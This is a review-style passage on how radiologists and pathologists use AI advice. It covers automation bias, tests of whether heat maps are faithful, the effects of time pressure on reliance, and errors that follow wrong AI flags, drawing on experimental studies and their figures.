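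The third department used AI to estimate the maturity of children's bones from a hand X-ray. The AI gave only an age, such as 11 years 8 months, and marked no location on the X-ray. When the radiologists disagreed with the number, they looked at the same X-ray and textbook pictures again and usually kept their first opinion. A heat map was available for the algorithm, but the hospital had not installed it. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the breast and bone-age radiologists as ignoring the AI or accepting it with little reflection, though in most of the cases they recount, the radiologists ignored it.

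The study can't isolate what made the chest department different, because the chest radiologists had richer images to explore than the other two groups, more time than the breast radiologists, and a higher opinion of what their software added. The study also doesn't show that their extra effort made their diagnoses more accurate.

None of the three was an emergency service. An emergency radiologist reading CTs can scroll, change the contrast and compare older scans, as the chest department could, but may have as little time as the breast department. The total time spent questioning flags depends mostly on how many there are. At about eight and a half minutes each, a radiologist could read 50 head CTs in seven hours. With the German software's error rates and a bleed in 5% of scans, about four would carry a flag. Questioning them would take five minutes if each took 74 seconds, the extra time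 associated with a false flag in the veterans' program. The Danish hospital's software flagged about 31% of scans, which would mean 15 flags and 19 minutes, enough time to read two more patients' scans. I expect radiologists would question flags carefully when there were four, but start dismissing them, as the breast radiologists did, when there were 15.

In emergency triage, radiologists also see the software's flag before forming an opinion, whereas the chest radiologists already had one when they saw the software's circles.

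### When the explanation supports a wrong answer

*Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (Applied Radiology, 2024) describes an experiment in which Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation. They asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays each with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. The design was split evenly between local explanations, which put a box around the region behind the diagnosis, and global ones, which showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

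| | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with a typical case |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Physicians who saw a box came to agree with the AI faster, whether it was right or wrong. They spent about 19 seconds on the advice, compared with about 23 for those who saw a typical case. The box helped them accept correct advice, but there is no sign it helped them catch errors. Only 429 readings came with wrong advice, so the small difference on those readings could easily be due to chance.

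Even if that difference is real, boxes would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than a quarter of the time. That threshold is low, but the Danish bleed detector would have fallen below it, because only 21% of its flags were right. Overall accuracy also counts every error equally, which an emergency department can't do.

Heat maps did better in a study led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, where they roughly halved automation bias. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, and finally with AI and Grad-CAM heat maps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the scale used to grade suspicion of cancer. When radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own decision,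 they followed it in 36.1% of cases without heat maps and 17.8% with them. Among the least experienced, the rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%.

The figures for junior radiologists come from only two people. Each read 30 such cases, so the fall from 41.7% to 20.0% is a drop from 25 of 60 cases to 12. All six radiologists had already seen the mammograms twice when they got the heat maps, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

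The two experiments made different comparisons, so they conflict less directly than they seem to. The chest X-ray study compared one explanation with another. It had no group that got advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether a box is worse than no explanation. The Milan study compared heat maps against no explanation.

The more important difference is probably how the researchers created the errors. In the chest X-ray study, expert radiologists prepared the explanations, including those for the wrong advice, so a false diagnosis of pneumonia came with a box around the supposed pneumonia that supported the error. In Milan, the researchers altered the network's recommendation. If they left the heat map unchanged, it still reflected the network's original assessment, and an attentive radiologist could notice that it didn't match the advice. With a real AI error, there is no such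 mismatch to notice, because the network produces both the wrong answer and the map. The Milan result therefore probably overstates how well heat maps protect against errors in ordinary use.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* makes the comparison that the chest X-ray study lacked. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays with either a black-box AI or one that explained its results. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.1% with the black box and 83.8% with explanations. Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease. If that figure is their sensitivity, specificity must have been about 68% with the black box and 77% with explanations, so all of the gain came from fewer false alarms. We would expect this if explanations mainly help people look at a marked spot and see that nothing is there.

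These experiments took place without a queue of emergency patients waiting. A radiologist in a hurry may look at the box, see something vaguely suspicious and move on, which would make the faster agreement in the chest X-ray study more worrying.

### Testing whether a heat map is faithful

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful heat map as one that identifies every region that substantially influenced the output and no others. A map that covers a tumour can look right and still be unfaithful if the network responded to something else in the image.

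One test scrambles the network's learned values and makes the heatmap again. If the map barely changes, it can't have depended on what the network learned. Another test hides the parts of the image that the map marks as hottest, to see whether the network's confidence falls. *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques* reports a map that passed both tests. Scrambling the network turned the sharply focused map into noise, and hiding the hottest 10% of pixels cut the network's confidence from 1.00 to about 0.35.

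Hiding pixels can mislead, because the score may fall simply because a grey patch in the middle of a brain is unlike anything in the training data. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* therefore recommends more natural ways of removing information. It also cites earlier research in which several heat-map methods identified the important pixels barely better than a random ranking did.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, do badly on these tests. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) covered one small square of each chest X-ray at a time and recorded which squares changed the answer. In most of the general models they tested, the hotter areas of the heat map tended to matter slightly less to the answer. One model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so no heat map could have shown which part of the image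 it had used. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed, but passing only meant beating chance. For one of them, the hottest point fell inside the radiologist's outline for 37.5% of findings, compared with 25% for shuffled maps.

Even a faithful map may not reveal an error. If the network mistakes a calcification for blood, the map will highlight the calcification, and a box would mark it too. Both networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained passed the scrambling test. The researchers then measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, to test whether this helped separate correct flags from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the convolutional network's maps scored 0.484 at the NIH, while its confidence scored 0.646. Adding the maps to the confidence score improved error detection by at most 0.011 across the three sites.

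In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose maps were most concentrated on the chest reduced it only to 50.3%.

This is strong evidence against using heat maps to warn of errors automatically. It is weaker evidence about what a radiologist could do with them, because the measure counted heat anywhere in the chest as a good sign. A radiologist might see that the hot spot lies on a harmless old rib fracture and reject the flag at once.

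### Explanation or proven reliability

Hildt describes two opposed camps in the debate over explainable medical AI, with little data to settle it. One camp holds that a tool with a good enough record doesn't need explanations. A leader of AI research at the hospital in the Lebovitz study took this view, saying that users accept the uncertainty "as long as you show users that the tool performs well." Lebovitz and colleagues reply that the radiologists they observed didn't simply rely on the three tools, even though all three had good published results. This counts against the leader's prediction but doesn't show that the radiologists were right to hold back, though they may have had good reason to doubt that the published accuracy would hold at their hospital.

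Hildt describes software in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. On recorded calls, it detected arrests faster than dispatchers did and missed fewer. But in a randomised trial, its alerts did not significantly increase the number of arrests that dispatchers recognised, apparently because dispatchers tended to ignore them. Some ethicists suggest that explanations would have helped. Too many false alerts or too little training could equally be to blame, and no researchers have asked the dispatchers why. A radiologist can look at the part of the scan that the AI has boxed, but the dispatchers had no image to check.

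In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) make the best case for explanation. They accept that testing can show an AI is reliable even if nobody knows how it works, but they worry about the doctor who disagrees with a reliable but opaque tool. She is probably wrong if she keeps to her own opinion, but deferring means abandoning her judgment without learning what was wrong with it. If the tool gave its reasons, she might discover a risk factor she had overlooked or spot one of the tool's rare mistakes, and over time she would become a better doctor.

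Lim and colleagues say this argument applies only to high-fidelity explanations, meaning those that match what the AI actually did. The faithfulness tests suggest that many heat maps wouldn't qualify. Lim and colleagues also concede that thinking through an AI's reasons takes time, and that in emergency medicine the harm from delay may outweigh the benefit. A radiologist could still get some of that benefit after the shift, by reviewing the night's disagreements with the AI the next day, when nobody is waiting for the report.

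Explanations can also raise trust in an AI without making that trust more deserved. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* found that explanations increased reported trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* notes that good explanations may partly offset the trust an AI loses through its errors. This helps the company selling the software but may endanger patients, since losing trust in an unreliable tool is the right response.

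When radiologists must decide quickly, the software's track record at their hospital is still a better basis for trust than an explanation of its reasoning. An explanation would add to that record only if it were quick to understand and accurately reflected how the software reached its result. Current heat maps often don't reflect this accurately.

Software that drafts reports could make the problem harder by producing reasons in fluent prose. Lim and colleagues compare an AI built to justify another AI's decisions to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend whatever she decides. A sentence explaining that a bright area is "consistent with acute blood because of its density and location" would read just as well if the area were calcium, so the radiologist would still have to look at the scan to tell which it is.

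## How time pressure changes the weight given to AI advice

Several experiments have found that people rely more on software when they are in a hurry, but others have found the opposite. Greater reliance seems the obvious result, because a radiologist in a hurry has less effort to spare for looking at a spot the software has boxed, comparing it with an older scan and deciding that the software is wrong.

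### Anchoring on the first answer

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep later judgments close to the first piece of information they get. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 and showed that even an irrelevant number could shift people's estimates towards it. The usual explanation is that people start from the anchor, adjust away from it as they think of reasons it is wrong, and stop when the answer seems good enough. Because adjusting takes effort, they tend to stop too soon.

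Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* that an AI recommendation is an anchor, a starting estimate that people adjust too little, and that people who are short of time stop adjusting even earlier. For example, software might give a 90% chance of a bleed. The radiologist notices a matching bright spot on the other side of the brain, which suggests calcium, and lowers the estimate to 50%. An older scan showing the same spot would lower it to almost nothing, but a radiologist who has no time to open that scan stops at 50%.

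If the radiologist has already looked at the images when the AI result appears, they may anchor on their own first impression, and time pressure would then keep them close to it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which criminal investigators under time pressure relied more on what they already believed and less on outside information. So anchoring predicts that time pressure will increase reliance on AI advice that comes before the radiologist's first look and reduce reliance on advice that comes after it.

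Direct evidence that time pressure strengthens anchoring is mixed. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe one study in which people using AI to predict students' performance moved less far from their anchor when time was short. In another study, on shoppers' price judgments, time pressure made no significant difference to anchoring.

### The weight of advice

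Researchers often measure reliance on a number by asking for an estimate, showing the advice and asking again:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

If a radiologist first estimates a 20% chance of a bleed, then sees the AI's estimate of 90% and moves to 55%, the weight given to the AI's advice is (55 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20), or 0.5. The weight is 0 if the radiologist ignores the AI and 1 if they adopt its estimate.

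People typically move their estimates only about 30% of the way towards advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. They seem to give more weight to advice from algorithms. The average shift was about 45% in one set of experiments, and 54% among general practitioners who used an algorithm to assess cancer risk.

The best weight to give the AI's advice depends on how accurate the reader and the AI are. If their errors are independent, it is the square of the reader's typical error divided by the sum of the squares of both typical errors. When the two are equally accurate, the weight is 0.5, which puts the best answer halfway between theirs. If the reader's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, the weight is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8.

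The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula divides by zero. When the two are close, small changes produce extreme values. For example, a reader who goes from 20% to 25% after the AI estimates 22% scores 2.5. A reader who moves away from the advice, dropping from 20% to 10% after the AI estimates 90%, scores −0.14. Many researchers cut off such values at 0 and 1, which can hide how people responded.

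One alternative divides the distance the reader moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. The result is always between 0 and 1, but it no longer shows whether the reader moved towards the advice or away from it. The reader who dropped from 20% to 10% scores 0.11, about the same as someone who moved slightly towards the AI.

Neither version works directly for an emergency flag, because a reader who can only report a bleed or no bleed can't move partway toward the AI's answer. Researchers would have to ask readers for a probability before and after the flag, or count how often readers change their answer.

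### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

The most relevant experiment tested pathologists, who read medical images but are not radiologists. Pathologists often estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because some genetic tests work only if there are enough of them. They usually do this by eye, since counting takes too long. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported the experiment, and *Stuck on Suggestions* analyses it more fully.

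The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one other laboratory professional. More than half had over 15 years of experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without AI, then did so again at least two weeks later with the AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images.

The AI was a real model, trained mainly on a different kind of image from those it had to analyse. It did very well on about half of the images and made sizeable errors on the rest. The screen also showed the cells it had detected, with a typical example of a tumour cell and a normal one.

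| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error alone, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The AI made the estimates more accurate overall, and experts who hurried with it did slightly better on average than experts who took their time without it. Reliance, measured with the version that always lies between 0 and 1, rose by 0.06 under the countdown, which was statistically significant. (The first report gives 0.49 and 0.55.)

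The researchers counted cases of automation bias using a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. A judgment counted if the expert was on the correct side of the cut-off when working alone but moved to the wrong side with the AI, whose estimate was also on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 judgments with AI, or about 7%. In another 29, a correct AI estimate led an expert to correct a mistake. So although the AI reduced the average error, experts who crossed the cut-off to agree with it were wrong more often than right.

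The 7% understates how often experts dropped a correct judgment to follow wrong AI advice, because the 560 judgments include cases where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. If, for example, the expert had initially been right and the AI wrong in a quarter of the judgments, the experts would have followed the AI in 27% of those cases.

Time pressure didn't make automation bias more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger, by about eight percentage points on average. The experts also moved further towards the AI in these cases, with reliance of 0.65 under the countdown and 0.58 without it. This is the study's most worrying result but also one of its weakest, because there were only 19 cases in each group and the errors varied widely. The eight-point gap could easily be due to chance, and Rosbach and colleagues did not test it for significance.

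### How much of the extra reliance was real

The researchers also fitted a model that treats each final estimate as a mixture of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. Without the countdown, the expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had a weight of 0.41. With the countdown, the weights shifted modestly, to 0.50 and 0.48. If the AI's estimate had been 20 points higher, the expert's final estimate would have been about 8 points higher without the countdown and 10 points higher with it.

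Some of the increase in measured reliance under time pressure may have nothing to do with the AI. An expert who judges the same image twice, weeks apart, often gives different answers. If someone says 30% the first time and 40% the second while ignoring an AI that says 50%, the study would record a reliance score of 0.5. Hurried estimates are probably more erratic, so the score could rise under the countdown even if nobody gave the AI's advice more weight.

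The model has a similar weakness. An expert's second estimate and the AI's estimate both tend to be near the true value, so they will partly agree even if the expert ignores the AI. The study did not measure this effect, which would have required a group that judged the images twice without AI.

Suppose the extra reliance was real all the same. It still may not have been a mistake. The experts' own average error grew from 13.6 to 15.3 points under the countdown, while the AI was unaffected by it. By the formula for the best weight, an expert who was right to give the AI a weight of 0.5 without the countdown should have given it about 0.56 with it. That rise is the same size as the one the researchers measured. (The calculation assumes that the AI's errors were independent of the experts', and it uses average errors as a stand-in for typical ones.)

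But the experts could not easily tell when to give the AI more weight. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first answer, and 0.30 when it was further away, which was still enough to move them in the wrong direction. The difference suggests that they recognised some of the bad advice, although a second look at the image would also have moved them towards the truth.

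Experience mattered more than the countdown. Each step up in experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15, was associated with a 0.06 decrease in reliance on the AI, which equals the increase associated with the countdown. Pathologists who were more confident in their first estimate also relied on the AI slightly less. Those who felt more confident with the AI's help relied on it more, perhaps because agreeing with it reassured them. These results don't show that experienced pathologists used the AI better, since some of the advice they discounted was right.

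Rosbach and colleagues also tested for confirmation bias, here meaning a greater readiness to accept advice that matches one's own mistake. If the expert and the AI make the same error, the agreement looks like independent confirmation. The experts followed the AI more closely when its estimate was near their own wrong one. The researchers expected the countdown to strengthen this tendency, but it seemed to weaken it. One reading is that hurried experts compared the AI's estimate less carefully with their own and moved towards it whether or not the two agreed. Time pressure would then make experts more willing to abandon a wrong estimate, but also easier to mislead when they were right.

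### Logic puzzles against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues ran two larger experiments with members of the public, who played doctors treating sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and the rules for choosing among several medicines. One medicine was best, a second was acceptable and the rest were wrong. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It also gave an intermediate symptom as its reason, which participants could check against the rules.

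Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Participants under time pressure had one timer for the whole session and another for the suggested 60 seconds per puzzle. The second timer turned orange and then red, but nobody had to stop when it ran out.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between timers and no timers. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that a participant copied. Among people who saw the advice first, over-reliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could have been due to chance.

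This is probably because the effect of time pressure continued after the timers were removed. People worked faster in an untimed shift when it followed a timed one than when it came first. Practice may explain some of the difference, because people get quicker at a new kind of puzzle. But if working under pressure does create a habit of speed, a radiologist who has just cleared a backlog may keep reading at the same pace when the list is short.

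For the second experiment, the researchers therefore gave each of 316 new participants a single 20-minute session, either with timers throughout or with none.

| | Accuracy without timers | Accuracy with timers | Over-reliance without timers | Over-reliance with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 36% | 44% |

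(A best answer scored 1 and a second-best one 0.5. The AI on its own would have scored 0.70.)

Over-reliance rose significantly, by 18 percentage points, among people who saw the advice first. They also sped up more than the other groups with AI, from 76 seconds per puzzle to 41. People who answered before seeing the advice went from 79 seconds to 55, and their over-reliance rose less. This is the best evidence that hurrying makes people accept bad advice, and it fits the idea that people anchor on the first answer they see.

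Some answers may have matched the AI's by coincidence. Time pressure alone makes people more likely to settle for the second-best medicine, and the researchers would count that as over-reliance if the AI had recommended the same one. Results from the people who worked without AI could have shown how often this happens, but the researchers did not report a comparable figure for them.

With a timer, accuracy fell by 15 points among people without AI but only three points among people with it. Following the AI more closely led people to copy more of its mistakes, but it also helped them avoid many of their own. This trade-off would be worse if the AI were less accurate or if its mistakes did more harm than the ones it prevented.

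Participants varied widely but fairly consistently in how readily they copied bad advice: those who did so often in the first ten minutes of the second experiment tended to do so in the next ten. The researchers looked for personality traits that would predict this and found only weak evidence of any. People who copied bad advice less often did better than both the AI alone and people without AI, even under time pressure, but people who copied it more often did not. An average rise in over-reliance can therefore include some readers whom time pressure barely affects and others who accept nearly everything.

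Without a timer, participants who got advice before answering only some of the puzzles copied bad advice more often than those who always got advice. This difference disappeared under time pressure, perhaps because hurrying had already made people rely more on the advice.

### Why some experiments find less reliance

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023), participants made a first decision, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. The researchers separately varied the time for looking at the problem and the time for the final decision. Participants followed the AI less when they had less time for the final decision. The effect of a shorter first look depended on the task. In general, participants tended to stick with their first answer.

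Anchoring predicts this if a person's own answer is the anchor. Someone who has already decided needs time to take in a conflicting suggestion, work out why it differs and change their mind. Without that time, it is easiest to keep the first answer, whereas in the pathology experiment and the puzzles with advice first, it was easiest to go along with the AI.

The order of events doesn't explain everything. The puzzle-solvers who answered before seeing the advice also copied slightly more bad advice under time pressure, when anchoring on their own answers should have made them copy less. But the timers shortened both stages, and they may have felt that a rushed first answer was less worth defending.

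Older research on automation is also divided. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Stephen Rice and others that found people depended more on automation under time pressure, and a 2022 study by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey that found they depended less. Rosbach's team concludes that the effect may vary with the task and the context.

Later researchers have sometimes treated it as settled that time pressure increases reliance on AI. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much people rely on AI tools when they write software, cites "robust evidence" for this. To test the measure, the researchers gave programmers either one hour or four hours for a task and checked whether the score was higher with the shorter limit. If time pressure sometimes reduces reliance, a valid measure could fail that test. A measure chosen because it rises under time pressure also can't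 provide independent evidence that time pressure increases reliance.

### What this implies for emergency radiologists

No published experiment appears to have varied how long emergency radiologists have to read scans with AI, so any conclusion about how time pressure affects them has to come from studies of other people doing other tasks.

The order of events is probably the best guide. A triage flag usually reaches the radiologist before they open the scan, as the advice did in the experiments where hurry increased reliance. Hurry should therefore make a radiologist more likely to go along with the flag. If the AI result arrives after the radiologist has formed an opinion, hurry may have the opposite effect, and a correct flag may come too late to change their mind. (Some hospitals could use this order deliberately, as a safeguard against over-reliance.)

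Radiologists can be right to give an AI flag more weight when they are in a hurry. In the earlier worked example, a radiologist who misses 5% of bleeds found none on a flagged scan, yet the chance of a bleed was still 6%. Reading at double speed nearly tripled major misses in one small test. If hurry raises this radiologist's miss rate to 13%, the chance of a bleed rises to more than 14%. Because a quick read is weaker evidence that a scan is clear, the radiologist should need less reason to look again.

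That is no reason to accept a flag without looking, especially at a hospital like the Danish one, where most flags were false.

Negative results, where the AI finds nothing, may be the bigger danger, and none of these experiments tested them. The pathologists and puzzle-solvers always got a specific answer, which they could compare with what they saw. With a negative result, a radiologist has no specific finding to compare with the scan, and skimming it saves several minutes. If people in a hurry choose whatever saves effort, time pressure should increase reliance on AI most when the result is negative.

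The size of the effect in an emergency department is unknown. A pathologist with ten seconds to judge one image faces a different kind of pressure from a radiologist who has eight minutes for a head CT and would like to finish it in six. Radiologists are also pressured by the queue of scans and by phone calls, neither of which sets a fixed time limit. In the experiment where participants chose medicine for aliens, mistakes harmed no one.

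An older pathology experiment came closer to the pressure of a queue. In *Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning*, trainees had one hour to diagnose 100 slides, some of them with AI heat maps that they could switch on and off. They had an average of 36 seconds per slide but could spend longer on difficult ones by hurrying through others, much as radiologists do with a worklist. In the afternoon, after a three-hour break, they worked without a time limit. Because the timed session always came first, the design can't fully separate the effect of hurry from the effects of practice and tiredness.

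Changes over a whole shift are even harder to predict. The puzzle sessions lasted 20 minutes and the pathologists judged 20 images per round, so neither experiment shows what happens in the tenth hour of a night shift. Tired radiologists might accept more AI flags to save effort, or they might have dismissed so many false ones by then that they hardly look at the next.

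## What radiologists do when the AI is wrong

Wrong AI advice can lead to two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on the advice, such as reporting a bleed because the software flagged a calcification as one. An error of omission is failing to act because the software raised no alarm, such as clearing a scan with a thin bleed that the software missed. Researchers have produced both in experiments by showing radiologists advice they knew was wrong. Radiologists can also give good advice too little weight, which was the main finding of the largest experiment.

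### Wrong categories on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

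| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong AI suggestions, an inexperienced reader typically got two or three right, while a very experienced reader got five or six. Inexperienced readers were significantly more likely than either of the more experienced groups to follow a suggestion that was too high.

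The two columns cover different mammograms, so some of the gap may exist because the 12 were harder to grade. Some readers may also have reached a wrong rating without copying the AI's, since the scale has several categories and they could have picked a different wrong one. But neither point is likely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points.

Readers in all three groups also gave a wrong rating about one time in five when the suggestion was right. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70% on the 40 mammograms. If the rates in the table apply to those 40, very experienced readers scored about 71% and inexperienced readers about 62%, so the inexperienced readers would have done better by copying every suggestion.

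### When the AI misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested readers on mistakes that a commercial AI product had actually made. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 mammograms without the AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with the AI's marks, each with a suspicion score out of 100. The researchers chose the set to include 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 normal mammograms it had wrongly marked.

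The AI had missed 14 cancers. A typical reader found ten of them when reading alone, but only five or six with the AI (median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%).

The readers did better with AI on the wrongly marked mammograms, with median specificity rising from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie shows one normal mammogram on which the AI had placed three marks, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. A low score may have reassured them about a spot that had worried them.

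The lower sensitivity and higher specificity could also have happened because readers became less willing to recall women in the second round, whatever the AI showed. The design can't rule this out because every reader used the AI second.

Readers' eye movements changed much less than their sensitivity did. On the cancers the AI had missed, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. The average time on each point fell from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. (AuntMinnie reports this second change for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports it for the wrongly marked mammograms.) Changes this small can hardly explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found without AI. They may have looked at many of those cancers and decided they were harmless, in which case telling readers to look harder would not help much. Averages over a whole mammogram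 could also hide a reader who skipped the spot with the cancer.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) showed in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* that wrong AI results can lead the same radiologists both to miss cancers and to raise false alarms. The radiologists read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT. They first read the X-rays without AI, then three more times with invented AI results. These results labelled four X-rays with cancer "normal" and eight without cancer "abnormal".

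| | Without AI | With wrong AI results |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 2.7% | 21–33% |
| Unnecessary follow-up CTs | 51% | 81–86% |

The increases are large, but the first row is based on only 20 readings per round, from five radiologists who each read the same four cancers. The researchers excluded a sixth radiologist, who partly saw through the cover story, so the results come only from radiologists who believed in the tool.

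Radiologists missed cancers least often in the round where the software drew boxes around its positive findings, although the cancers they missed had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other X-rays, leaving more attention for the ones labelled normal. That round always came last, so practice may have helped too.

They also cite an experiment with computer-aided detection (CAD), an older kind of software that marks mammograms. When CAD missed a cancer, 21% of readers using it reported the cancer, compared with 46% of a separate group reading without it.

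### False flags on the arteries of the brain

The experiment closest to emergency imaging concerns aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst and bleed into the space around the brain. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine readers each read 20 MR scans of the brain's arteries twice, once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the software had flagged something harmless, such as a loop in an artery.

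Three of the readers were trainees with no more than a year of neuroradiology, three were qualified radiologists and three were neuroradiologists. The table shows how often each group was certain that a falsely flagged spot was not an aneurysm.

| Readers | Without AI | With the false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Qualified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

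Only the change among trainees was statistically significant. They also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of these spots, up from nine, and catheter angiography, which is invasive, for one spot in each condition. So the false flags mostly led to doubt and recommendations for extra scans.

The same software helped the trainees find real aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though that drop could have been due to chance. A hospital worried about missed aneurysms might accept that trade-off. All three groups also read faster with AI, averaging 136 seconds per scan instead of 179.

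The scans came from an outpatient practice, and nobody was waiting for the results. The readers had instructions to look at the AI's marks before the original images, and all five sample cases they saw beforehand had correct flags. The experiment tested only false flags, so it can't show how readers respond when the software misses an aneurysm. But many readers told the researchers they trusted the company to have tuned its product for high sensitivity, and they showed little concern about misses. That attitude could easily lead them to overlook an aneurysm the software hadn't flagged.

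### Too little weight on good advice

Agarwal and colleagues studied 227 radiologists, most of them working for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. For each chest X-ray, the radiologists estimated the probability of several findings, sometimes after seeing an algorithm's probabilities. The researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer. By that standard, the algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of a radiologist's estimate with the algorithm's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

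When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own estimates were about 18% closer to the AI's but no more accurate on average, and reading took about 4% longer. Giving radiologists the patient's history, which the algorithm never used, reduced their error by 4%.

To explain this, the researchers modelled how a radiologist combines two sources of evidence:

log(odds with AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds without AI)

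The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which its result should multiply the odds of disease. A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own (d). In the version of the model that best fitted the data, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own.

If a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) and the AI's result should multiply those odds by 16, the correct answer is 80% (odds of 4 to 1). With the estimated weights, the radiologist reaches only about 38%.

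The AI made some readings worse. Giving its advice too little weight loses some of the benefit, but it can't explain this harm, because even a small adjustment in the right direction is better than having no AI. The researchers trace the harm to a second mistake. Radiologists treated the AI's result as new evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just read.

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a suspicious shadow and puts the probability of the finding at 60%, then the AI gives 30%. Taken alone, 30% is evidence for the finding, because it is three times the usual rate. Under the model, a radiologist who treats it that way raises the estimate to about 67%. But the algorithm probably detected the same shadow and gave it a lower probability, which is a reason to go below 60%. In the experiment, radiologists tended to raise their estimates when the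 AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, although combining the evidence correctly would on average have lowered them.

The gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The researchers sorted readings by comparing the correct response to the AI with the response of a radiologist who ignored the overlap.

| Predicted response to the AI | Share of readings | Measured change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
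| Right direction, not too far | 25% | 9.5 points lower |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52% | 3.2 points higher |
| Wrong direction | 23% | 4.2 points higher |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to a negligible increase in error of about 0.2 points. The AI helped most when it gave a finding a probability near zero and did harm when it gave a mid-range probability.

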